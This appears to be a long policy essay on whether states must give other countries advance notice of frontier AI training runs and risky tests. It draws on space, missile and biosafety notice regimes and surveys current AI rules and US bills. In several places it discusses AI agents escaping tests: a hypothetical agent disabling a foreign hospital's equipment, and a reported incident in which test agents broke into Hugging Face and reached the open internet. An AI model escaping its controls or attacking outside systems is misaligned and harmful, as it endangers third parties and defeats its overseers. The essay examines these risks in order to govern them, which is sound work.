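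The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about greenhouse gases. In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the court held that the duty to prevent harm covers global environmental problems as well as direct harm from one country to another. Some governments had argued that the duty does not extend to a global process to which everyone contributes. The court also called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" and held that states must regulate private companies.

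This opinion answers the objection that a rule for neighbours cannot apply to a danger that all countries share. Advisory opinions are not binding, however. The General Assembly voted to support this one in May 2026, but Global Issues' *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the eight states that voted against. The United States has most of the leading AI developers. IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* reports that the Assembly called on all states to comply with the opinion and requested a report in 2027 on how to achieve compliance.

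### The treaty version

The 1991 Espoo Convention makes much of this binding treaty law, mainly for European countries. It lists activities that need a cross-border impact assessment, such as oil refineries and thermal power stations. The assessment must describe reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead, and identify gaps in knowledge. The country planning the activity must send other countries a notice describing it and its possible effects abroad, and give them a reasonable time to reply.

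AI is not on the Espoo Convention's list of activities that can require notice to neighbouring countries. A large gas-fired power station for a data centre could therefore require notice because of its smoke, but training a model there would not. The International Law Commission decided against a list for its own articles on preventing transboundary harm because technology would soon outdate it. Neither the United States nor China is a party to the convention.

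### Does harm from software count?

The draft articles cover harm to people, property or the environment, but only if it comes from the "physical consequences" of an activity. The International Law Commission added these words to exclude harm from monetary, economic and similar policies. It also specified that the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity. In its example, harm from a weapons stockpile counts if the stockpile explodes by accident, because the materials are explosive by nature, but not if the weapons are used in a war, because storing them does not entail using them.

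By analogy, the articles would probably not cover a criminal's misuse of a published model. An AI agent that escapes from a test and disables equipment in a foreign hospital is more like the accidental explosion, since nobody else has to decide to do harm. The articles seem better read as covering the escape, because the computers and the equipment that fails are physical, and the commission wanted to exclude matters like interest rates. A strict reader could still object that the harm comes from instructions and data, not from anything physical about the test.

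It is far from settled whether harm caused by software counts as a "physical" consequence. The International Law Commission did not discuss software, and Egypt's delegate was still asking for a definition of "physical" consequences in 2022. Job losses and false information would be excluded either way, while deleted or stolen data is a borderline case.

A bigger problem is that the draft articles, the text that best fits AI, are not binding. They protect people and property as well as the environment. The customary duty that the ICJ applied in 2010, 2015 and 2025 is binding, but the court stated it as a duty to protect the environment. The duty in *Corfu Channel* is also binding, and it is broader. It could require a government to act once the government knew that an agent on its territory was attacking foreign computers, but it is much less useful beforehand, when nobody knows whether the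 agent will get out.

### When is a risk significant?

According to the International Law Commission, significant harm is more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The Commission considers the probability and size of the harm together, so a risk qualifies if it involves either a high chance of significant harm or a low chance of disaster.

An ordinary retraining run that slightly improves a model would not meet this standard. A test of agents with even a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting down another country's electricity supply might meet it, because the outcome would be disastrous. But nobody can measure such a probability with much confidence. The articles set no minimum probability, and Malaysia's delegate wanted "significant" defined too.

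The commission's test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a developer cannot avoid it by sincerely believing the activity is safe. For frontier AI, the best-informed observers mostly work for the developers. But states have a continuing duty to identify dangerous activities, and the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that they must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge the risk. Together, these duties make a fairly good case that a government with frontier developers on its territory must examine their models, or have them examined, before concluding that it has nothing to notify.

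An activity can also become risky after it starts. The commission's example is a safe reservoir that an earthquake weakens. This could apply to an AI model that a company has used internally for months before anyone discovers what it can do.

### What a state owes when a private company runs the experiment

A state must regulate companies with "due diligence", the care one would expect of a good government. It is responsible for its own failure to do so, but not automatically for what a company does. The International Court of Justice requires a state to have laws, a way to enforce them and enough vigilance to make them work. It does not require the state to succeed in preventing harm, so a disaster alone does not prove that the state broke the law. The standard rises with the danger and with the state's wealth and expertise, so the United States has to do more than a poor country.

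A government cannot use its own weak laws as a defense. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that this ignored a state's duty to change inadequate laws. After pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

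The draft articles would require government permission for any AI experiment within their scope, so a voluntary scheme would not be enough. Customary law gives governments more freedom to choose the method, but a government would find it hard to defend having no rules at all for an activity it considered potentially catastrophic.

A company from one country can also train its model in another. The commission gives priority to territory, so the country with the data centre is normally the state of origin, even if it knows little about the model. The drafters of the articles argued over a similar problem. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls the Bhopal disaster, a gas leak at a chemical plant in India controlled by the American company Union Carbide. An earlier draft presumed that the host country knew the risks unless evidence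 showed otherwise, and many developing countries objected. Where the company's home country also has jurisdiction, the final commentary requires both states to comply. This is sensible for AI because the home government will often find it easier to get information from the company.

### Whom to notify when every country is at risk

A widely used model, or an agent with internet access, could cause harm in almost any country. The International Law Commission mostly had in mind a few neighbouring states communicating through diplomatic channels, but it also said that if a state cannot identify every country at risk beforehand, it must notify the others once it knows who they are. A state can share information that concerns many countries through a suitable international organisation.

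Sending one notice to an international body is more practical than sending nearly 200 diplomatic letters. Consultation is harder because any affected state can ask for it. It is still manageable because those states have no veto, so the state of origin can group their objections, answer them and then decide.

Timing may be a more serious obstacle. In six months, OpenAI could in principle repeat the Grok 4 training run about thirty times using all its chips. If a developer waited the full six months before each new run, open-weight models might also nearly catch up with its own in cyber skills.

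The climate opinion suggests a way to reduce the delay. The International Court of Justice accepted that states may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities, as long as they assess particularly significant projects individually. A government could assess routine training as a class and give individual notice only for runs likely to produce new and dangerous abilities. The court also required notice only where it is necessary for working out how to prevent the harm, so a government could try to avoid giving notice by claiming that other states had nothing useful to add.

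### Must states already regulate catastrophic AI risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they must. The argument has four steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the chance is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm.
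3. This is a general principle of international law, and it applies to any threat to humanity's existence, including threats that are not environmental.
4. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Together with precaution, it requires states to regulate AI now.

A state's human-rights duties have an advantage over its duty to prevent cross-border harm. Lawyers dispute how far human-rights duties extend to people abroad, but a threat of extinction also endangers the state's own population, so its government would have to act even if it owed foreigners nothing. This advantage does not apply to smaller disasters that affect only other countries. The right to life also does not depend on "physical consequences" or on damage to the environment.

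The third step is the most doubtful. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns environmental damage and calls for "cost-effective" measures. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to how much care a state must take to protect the environment. Both fall short of a free-standing duty to guard against every possible catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

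Other critics reject precaution itself. They argue that it can forbid every option, because regulation also has risks, such as the loss or delay of useful inventions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed a California AI safety bill as a response to "speculative fiction". Druzin and colleagues answer that scientific proof may come too late. This is a good reply to the demand for certainty but a weaker one to the objection about the risks of regulation, because a very strict rule could also do great harm. The precautionary principle works best as a reason to take inexpensive measures early, such as testing models and reporting the results.

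Even if all four steps are right, they establish only that states must regulate, and leave open whether that means requiring notice, issuing licences or stopping training altogether. A government could pass a modest testing law and argue that it had done enough.

Another state would also struggle to get a ruling against the state conducting the activity. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Martin and Moore (2025) conclude in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* that existing law, including the biodiversity treaty, would only weakly restrain a country that tried to cool the planet alone. The law applies much more easily to the reflective particles used for such cooling than to AI, since the particles are plainly physical and affect the environment directly.

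## How advance notice works for space experiments, missile launches and modified organisms

In the early 1960s the United States announced two experiments in orbit beforehand and ran them despite objections from scientists in other countries. One ruined several satellites, and the other did almost no harm to astronomy.

### Starfish Prime

In the Starfish Prime test of 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976) reports that the government had announced the test's yield, altitude and time. Listeners in Wellington, New Zealand, followed the countdown by radio.

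Critics feared the test would damage the Van Allen belts, zones of charged particles around the Earth discovered only in 1958. In May 1962, a reporter asked President Kennedy about the test. He joked that "Van Allen says it's not going to affect the belt, and it's his", and added that his government was studying the protests to see whether they had scientific merit (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*).

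The explosion created a new radiation belt, and about a tenth of its electrons were still there a year later. Ariel, a joint British-American satellite, was 7,400 kilometres from the explosion, but four days later it was working only intermittently because the radiation had degraded its solar cells. Two American satellites stopped transmitting within five weeks. Hoerlin counts three damaged satellites, while the Stimson Center lists at least six, including the Soviet Kosmos 5. Whether Kosmos 5 was damaged is uncertain, since it supplied radiation data for four months. War on the Rocks quotes Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, as later writing that the result contradicted all the predictions.

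The notice was accurate about the explosion, but the official reassurance about its effects was wrong. Knowing the date and altitude did little to help anyone with a satellite already in orbit. Earlier notice could have prevented the damage only if outsiders could have checked the American calculations and persuaded the government to wait. The damage had more influence than the protests. NASA's administrator used it to argue for keeping later nuclear tests at lower altitudes, and the government cancelled one planned for 1,300 kilometres. Hoerlin, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, regretted the cancellation and thought the scientific gains from Starfish outweighed the harm.

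### Project West Ford

Project West Ford was meant to keep long-distance radio working through a nuclear war. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory wanted to surround the Earth with a belt of 1.8-centimetre copper needles that would reflect radio signals and be almost impossible to destroy. *'Setting Fire to the Last Forest'* (Barentine, 2025) describes how astronomers came to oppose the project. They expected the needles to scatter light and radio waves into their telescopes, and they worried even more about the denser belts that might follow a successful test.

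Lincoln Laboratory gave scientists the basic design of the needle belt by October 1960, a year before the first launch. In spring 1961 the Space Science Board, which advised the US government, sent technical papers to 1,100 members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), 800 of them outside the United States. But the Air Force kept details of the orbit and the needle dispenser secret. William Liller, a Harvard astronomer who calculated how bright the belt would be, complained that he could not check the two most important numbers.

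The board's review was also less independent than it looked. In April 1960 its expert committee recommended ending the project. The board's chairman, Lloyd Berkner, believed the military would go ahead anyway and that astronomers would have more influence if they cooperated. He pressured individual members, and in June the committee reversed its advice.

Berkner was partly right about influence. A change of rocket plans would have put the needles in an orbit where they might stay for more than 20 years, so the astronomers advising the board urged the Air Force to wait until it could reach the intended orbit. The launch slipped from May to October 1961. In August the White House also promised to plan no further launches until scientists, including foreign ones, had assessed the first. Scientific American's *A Fight for the Purity of the Night Sky* reports that managers made further changes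 in response to astronomers before the second launch.

But the astronomers could not stop the experiment. In August 1961 the IAU appealed to governments not to make such launches until it was beyond doubt that they would not damage astronomy. The United States launched two months later, but the needles did not spread out. By May 1962 the IAU's West Ford committee was willing to accept a second attempt, which succeeded in May 1963. At the last firm sighting by telescope, nine days after launch, the belt was about 1.6% as bright as the night sky. Most of the separated needles fell back to Earth around the start of 1966.

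Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist on a panel that advised the president, thought the government had set a good precedent by opening the question to the world's scientists a year ahead. He argued that a rule against all irreversible acts, whatever the balance of risks, would stop only responsible actors. The British radio astronomer Bernard Lovell objected to the "attitude of mind" that allowed such a project without international agreement. Two astronomers at Palomar Observatory agreed that the test was harmless but calculated that a belt with 100 times the payload would at first be four times as bright as the natural night sky. Purcell's argument is persuasive for a single test, but it does not address the worry about what a successful test leads to, a worry people also have about small climate experiments.

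### The duty to consult under Article IX

West Ford and Starfish Prime took place while governments were negotiating the first rules for outer space. Lovell had linked the two in a May 1962 speech, asking that such projects go ahead only by international agreement. A United Nations record of the later treaty talks quotes a 1962 Soviet draft that would have required a country to get other countries' agreement before taking any measure that might hinder their peaceful use of space. The United States had promised to consult before repeating West Ford, but told a UN committee that it would not accept consultation or approval as a condition of its space activities.

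The compromise was a duty to consult other states without giving them a veto. It appeared in a UN declaration in 1963 and then in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Barentine traces Article IX partly to the astronomers' protests. Under the treaty text, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, a state must "undertake appropriate international consultations" before an activity or experiment if it has "reason to believe" it would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful activities in space. The duty extends to experiments by the state's nationals, so it covers private companies. Another state that has reason to expect such interference may request consultation. *SPS International Agreements* calls the duty firm and notes that a state that refused to consult could face UN dispute settlement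 procedures.

Both American experiments would probably have met this test. Kennedy's government could have claimed it had no reason to expect harm from Starfish, but the protests it was reviewing would have weakened that claim. Article IX does not specify whom to consult, how early to start or what to disclose. Article XI asks states to inform the UN and the public about their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable", but allows them to do so afterwards.

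According to Listner's *The Paradox of Article IX and National Security Space Activities*, no state had formally used Article IX as of 2022. China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, and none invoked the duty to consult beforehand. Japan asked China for an explanation only after the 2007 test. Western intelligence agencies had probably known the test was coming, but a request for consultation could have exposed their sources. In 2008 the United States announced well in advance that it would shoot down a failing satellite, but no state requested consultation. No state had used Article IX over Starlink, SpaceX's large satellite network, either, although astronomers' complaints about it resemble those about West Ford.

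Listner blames states' failure to consult on secrecy and the wording of the duty. Consulting about a weapons test would give rivals clues about the weapon, and a state that requested consultation would encourage others to pry into its programmes. The word "potentially" also sets the threshold so low that almost any launch could qualify, which makes the duty easy to ignore. He suggests that decades of silence may have created an unwritten exemption for national security, though he calls it notional for now. This seems doubtful, because these states may have preferred to keep their secrets without believing that the law exempted them.

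He also quotes Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, who defended the unannounced 2021 test. Dvorkin pointed out that Russia warns the United States before testing intercontinental missiles but has no duty to do so before testing anti-satellite weapons.

### Why rivals give notice of missile launches

The practice Dvorkin described rests on an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988. The agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The launching side must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land at least 24 hours ahead. The notice goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange such messages around the clock.

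The agreement requires very little else. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. For a submarine launch, the sender can give the location as a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The sender also chooses how large an impact area to declare. The other side has no right to object.

Each side gains from sending these notices as well as from receiving them. A country that tests a missile does not want its rival to mistake the test for an attack and fire back. The notice reveals little, because the rival's satellites and radars would detect the launch within minutes anyway, and it omits details of the missile's performance, which could speed up a race between close rivals. The same satellites and radars would also show whether a country had launched without giving notice.

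The arrangement has survived very bad relations. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Pentagon said that Russia had properly notified it before testing its new Sarmat missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, while the 1988 agreement has no end date. Because the two governments do not publish most of the messages, outsiders cannot calculate how often they comply.

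In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, but the Kremlin said its centre had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving one. Russia evidently saw a benefit in warning a nuclear rival even while attacking another country.

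The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended launch notices to many more countries. More than 140 states have joined. They promise to give notice before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets, stating the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Austria runs the contact point that circulates the notices. The code is not legally binding and sets no minimum lead time.

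The code's record is weaker. The United States at first sent no launch notices under it, and in 2008 Russia stopped sending its own, complaining that others were not doing their part. Both later took part. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined the code, though some of them give notice in other ways. States seem to give notice most reliably to countries that might retaliate. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and China has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it told the United States beforehand, but Japan's government said it had received no notice.

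### Consent before a modified organism arrives

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that countries adopted in 2000, goes beyond notice and requires prior consent. It covers living modified organisms, such as seeds, fish or insects whose genes scientists have altered with modern biotechnology. Before an exporter first sends such an organism to a country for release into the environment, that country has to agree:

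1. The exporter, or its government, writes to the importing country's authority. It describes the organism, the genetic change, the intended use and any earlier risk assessment.
2. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and explain which procedure it will follow.
3. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, it must approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated time. Days spent waiting for information it has requested do not count.

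If the importing country misses a deadline, the exporter may not treat its silence as consent. This protects countries with few biologists or officials, which might otherwise approve an organism by falling behind. The decision must rest on a risk assessment, which the importing country can require the exporter to conduct and pay for. The importing country must give reasons for its decision unless it consents without conditions. It can refuse even when the science is uncertain.

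The procedure has large exemptions. It does not apply to later shipments of the same organism for the same use, to organisms passing through a country, or to those going to a closed facility such as a laboratory. The protocol does not cover most medicines for people. A milder rule applies to crops for food, animal feed or processing, which make up most of the trade. A country that approves such a crop for domestic use must report this within 15 days to the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database, and importing countries can then apply their own laws. A shipment of maize for animal feed can therefore avoid the consent procedure, even though some of the grains could grow if they spilled.

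Several of the largest exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Argentina and Canada, never joined the Cartagena Protocol. Their companies must still follow importing countries' national rules, so the protocol has probably had more effect by encouraging governments to write such rules than through its own procedure. Any consent rule also depends on border control. Farmers in southern Brazil were planting modified soybeans smuggled from Argentina before the country had settled whether to allow them, and in 2003 the government gave in and legalised the sale of their harvest.

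The protocol can require consent because each shipment has a destination country to ask. This does not work when the organism crosses borders by itself. Some researchers want to release mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that almost all offspring inherit and that can therefore spread through a wild population. The country that imports them for release can refuse, but its neighbours cannot use the procedure to refuse, even if the mosquitoes are likely to cross the border. A country that develops the mosquitoes itself needs no one's consent under the procedure.

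### The working parts of a notice system

Any notice system has seven parts, whether or not its authors wrote them all down.

| Part | Outer Space Treaty, Article IX | 1988 missile agreement | Cartagena consent procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to expect potentially harmful interference | Any launch of a covered missile | First import for release |
| Sender | The state planning or supervising the activity | The launching state | The exporter or its government |
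| Recipient | Not specified | The other side's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center | The importing country's authority |
| Content | Not specified | Date, launch area, impact area | Organism, genetic change, use, risks |
| Lead time | Before the activity | At least 24 hours | Up to 270 days for a decision, or longer if extended |
| Reply | Consultation, no veto | None needed | Consent or refusal |
| Record | None required | Messages between the centres | Decisions in a shared database |

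The difference in **triggers** best explains why the missile agreement works and Article IX does not. Whether a missile is about to fly is a matter of fact. Under Article IX, a state must first conclude that its own experiment might harm others, so giving notice amounts to admitting that risk. A factual trigger has gaps, as the Oreshnik showed, but a state cannot avoid it by judging the risk to be low.

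The **sender** of a notice should know the details and be accountable to a government. The Cartagena Protocol lets the exporter write the notice but requires the exporter's government to make the exporter legally responsible for its accuracy. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty puts the whole duty on the state, which may know less than the company running the experiment.

The choice of recipient matters because a notice has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was. During the earlier Outer Space Treaty negotiations, Japan had proposed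 sending notices through the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet Union objected that direct messages would be faster, and the final text named no office.

What a notice should contain depends on what the recipient has to decide. A date and place are enough to prevent a false alarm, but Starfish and West Ford show that outsiders who want to judge an experiment's effects also need the calculations behind it. The Cartagena Protocol handles secrecy better than the other systems because it lets an exporter ask the importing country to keep commercial details confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans.

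**Lead time** should match what recipients need to do with the notice. A day is long enough to alert radar crews, but 270 days may be barely enough for a small ministry to assess a new organism. Observatories got six days' warning before the second West Ford launch, which was enough time to point telescopes. The argument over whether to launch had already taken more than two years.

A missile launch notice requires no reply, which is one reason rivals tolerate it. Replies improved the West Ford experiment, even though nobody abroad could forbid it, because the Space Science Board had set up a committee to receive them. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires consultation but doesn't provide such a body. The Cartagena Protocol gives the importing country's reply legal force, but this also lets one slow authority hold up a harmless import.

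A common record of notices makes it easier to tell later who complied. China claimed that it had alerted the United States and Japan before its 2007 anti-satellite test, but without such a record there was no simple way to check. Missile launches are easier to police than experiments like West Ford because they are visible. West Ford's managers could have avoided years of protest by keeping it secret. Joseph Turner, an editor at the journal *Science*, wrote in 1961 that other countries would almost certainly never have detected the belt if the United States had told nobody.

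## Advance notice of AI training runs and tests

The main AI rules now in force require a developer to inform its home government or the regulator of a market where it sells, but none requires it to warn other countries. Most apply only when the developer is about to release a model.

### Current rules and a revoked one

The developer sends the notice under all four of these rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | What follows |
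|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Safety duties, no waiting period |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic data | US government | Quarterly, under a draft rule | Nothing automatic |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, and yearly revenue above $500 million | State Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | Nothing automatic |
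| June 2026 US framework (voluntary) | Score on secret tests of hacking ability | US government | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government testing, no formal veto |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before training. Developers have two weeks to give notice once they know that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP, and they usually know this before the run starts because they plan their computing budgets well ahead. If the two weeks began only when a model passed the threshold, the deadline would be far too slow. A run the size of Grok 4's, which was fifty times the threshold, would take about two months on a tenth of OpenAI's chips and pass the threshold in little more than a day.

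The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but it can keep training without waiting for an answer. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaching them. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether a company must give notice of a model that it uses only internally.

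President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned training as well as training under way. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and who held the model's weights (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would have given real advance notice by including runs planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

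California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in covering models that a company has not released. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company escapes its controls. They must also send confidential summaries of their assessments of such risks to the state. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can propose a different schedule, so a summary may arrive long after the use it describes began. New York and Illinois have passed related laws.

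The June 2026 framework is based on the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, though the wording would also allow just one day. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

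The order also rules out using this framework to create mandatory licences, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A developer may therefore treat a voluntary notice as a request for permission, which gives it a reason to send one but also to disclose as little as possible.

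### Proposals for notice before training begins

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" and to be open about how they did it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked out what that could mean in practice. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could disclose before a frontier run:

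- when training will start and end
- how many FLOP it will use
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences, and how the company protects it from tampering
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for unexpected abilities during the run
- where the data centre is, who owns it, what powers it and how much computing power it has
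- what physical, staff and computer security is in place
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Regulators can check several of these items against each other. A company might report a 60-day run on 170,000 H100 chips that will use 10^26 FLOP. Those chips could perform nearly nine times as many operations in that time, so the company would be using about 11% of their peak, compared with a little under 60% for Grok 4. A regulator would want to know what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. Belfield similarly says that expected capability should roughly match the amount of computation and data. Early notice also lets government testers keep staff free for when training ends.

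Kolt and colleagues would ask for more technical detail about upcoming runs, including the model's design and the goals that training rewards. Only governments would receive this detail. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments regulate frontier training runs in stages. Developers would first have to give notice of a run, then also present a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, and eventually get approval in advance, as governments already require for rocket launches. Under this proposal, only companies that accepted oversight could buy large numbers of advanced chips.

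Some developers now support part of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally.

### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI before it, and none was law.

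Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the proposals, in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to join a public register. They would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The government would learn from the register who trains frontier models, but not when the next run starts. A start-up that spent billions on training but had almost no revenue would not have to register.

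The July version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no new text had followed. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and licensed private organisations would check the models.

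The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November and are still seeking comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models improve. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect, during which companies could train several more generations of models.

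MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a narrower bipartisan bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA each model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company could release the model. Under the Cartagena Protocol, by contrast, failure to respond in time does not count as consent.

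Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the next one, which Democrats will control. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, and he could veto a bill. In September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mainly on measures such as safety audits.

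### What should trigger a notice

Training compute is the most common trigger for advance notice. A developer can calculate it before a run starts, and outsiders can estimate it, so a company can't avoid giving notice by judging its own model to be safe. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, finds reference points near 10^26 FLOP in South Korean and Chinese rules as well as American proposals. This similarity would help if countries ever wanted a common rule. But compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, and it doesn't show how the company will use the model.

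Measured capability is closer to the danger, but a developer can measure it only once there is a model to test, which is why Belfield uses compute instead. By then the riskiest internal tests may already have taken place, since those tests are how developers measure capability. A developer could also delay its notice by delaying the measurement. The June framework's threshold is also classified, so a company may not know in advance whether a model will count. The framework covers only hacking, so a model that was much better at designing biological viruses than at breaking into computers would not qualify.

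Planned internal use for AI research would be a better trigger for notice when the danger is that models speed up the development of their successors. A company knows when it intends to start, and the first day of use is fairly clear. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build a more advanced one, and a notice could start that period. The trigger would have to be the first such use of each new model, because researchers at the leading companies now use AI agents all day and a rule that covered every use would produce a continuous stream of notices.

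None of the laws or bills makes the removal of safeguards a trigger for notice. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then test a version without those refusals to learn the worst it could do. Removing safeguards is a clear-cut event that the company knows about beforehand, like a missile launch. But these tests are very common and mostly harmless. A question-and-answer test of a model's knowledge of chemistry endangers nobody abroad, while a test in which agents run code and attack networks might.

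A sensible rule would probably combine these triggers. Compute would determine which developers the rule covers, and specific events would determine when they must give notice. These events could include the start of a frontier run, the first use of a new model in AI research, and any test in which agents without normal safeguards might be able to reach outside computers.

### One test under each rule

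Suppose a large Californian company has trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and has not released it. Staff want to find out how well the model can hack, so they remove its safeguards and set agents to break into a mock corporate network for a week. The machines are isolated except for one server, which fetches software from the internet. Nobody has found a way through that server, though one may exist.

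In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes the models escaping onto the open internet, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the test used a model OpenAI had not released.

| Rule or proposal | Notice before the test? | What the company would have to disclose |
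|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | That the model passed 10^25 FLOP, if it is meant for the EU market |
| SB 53 | No | A periodic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| June 2026 framework | No | Nothing, unless it volunteers |
| American AI Security Act | No | The model and its safety tests, before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably not | Catastrophic risk from internal use, if it finds any |
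| MONITOR Act | Probably not | The model, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Probably | The model, before internal deployment |
| Belfield's list | Partly | Who would test the model and for how long, before training |

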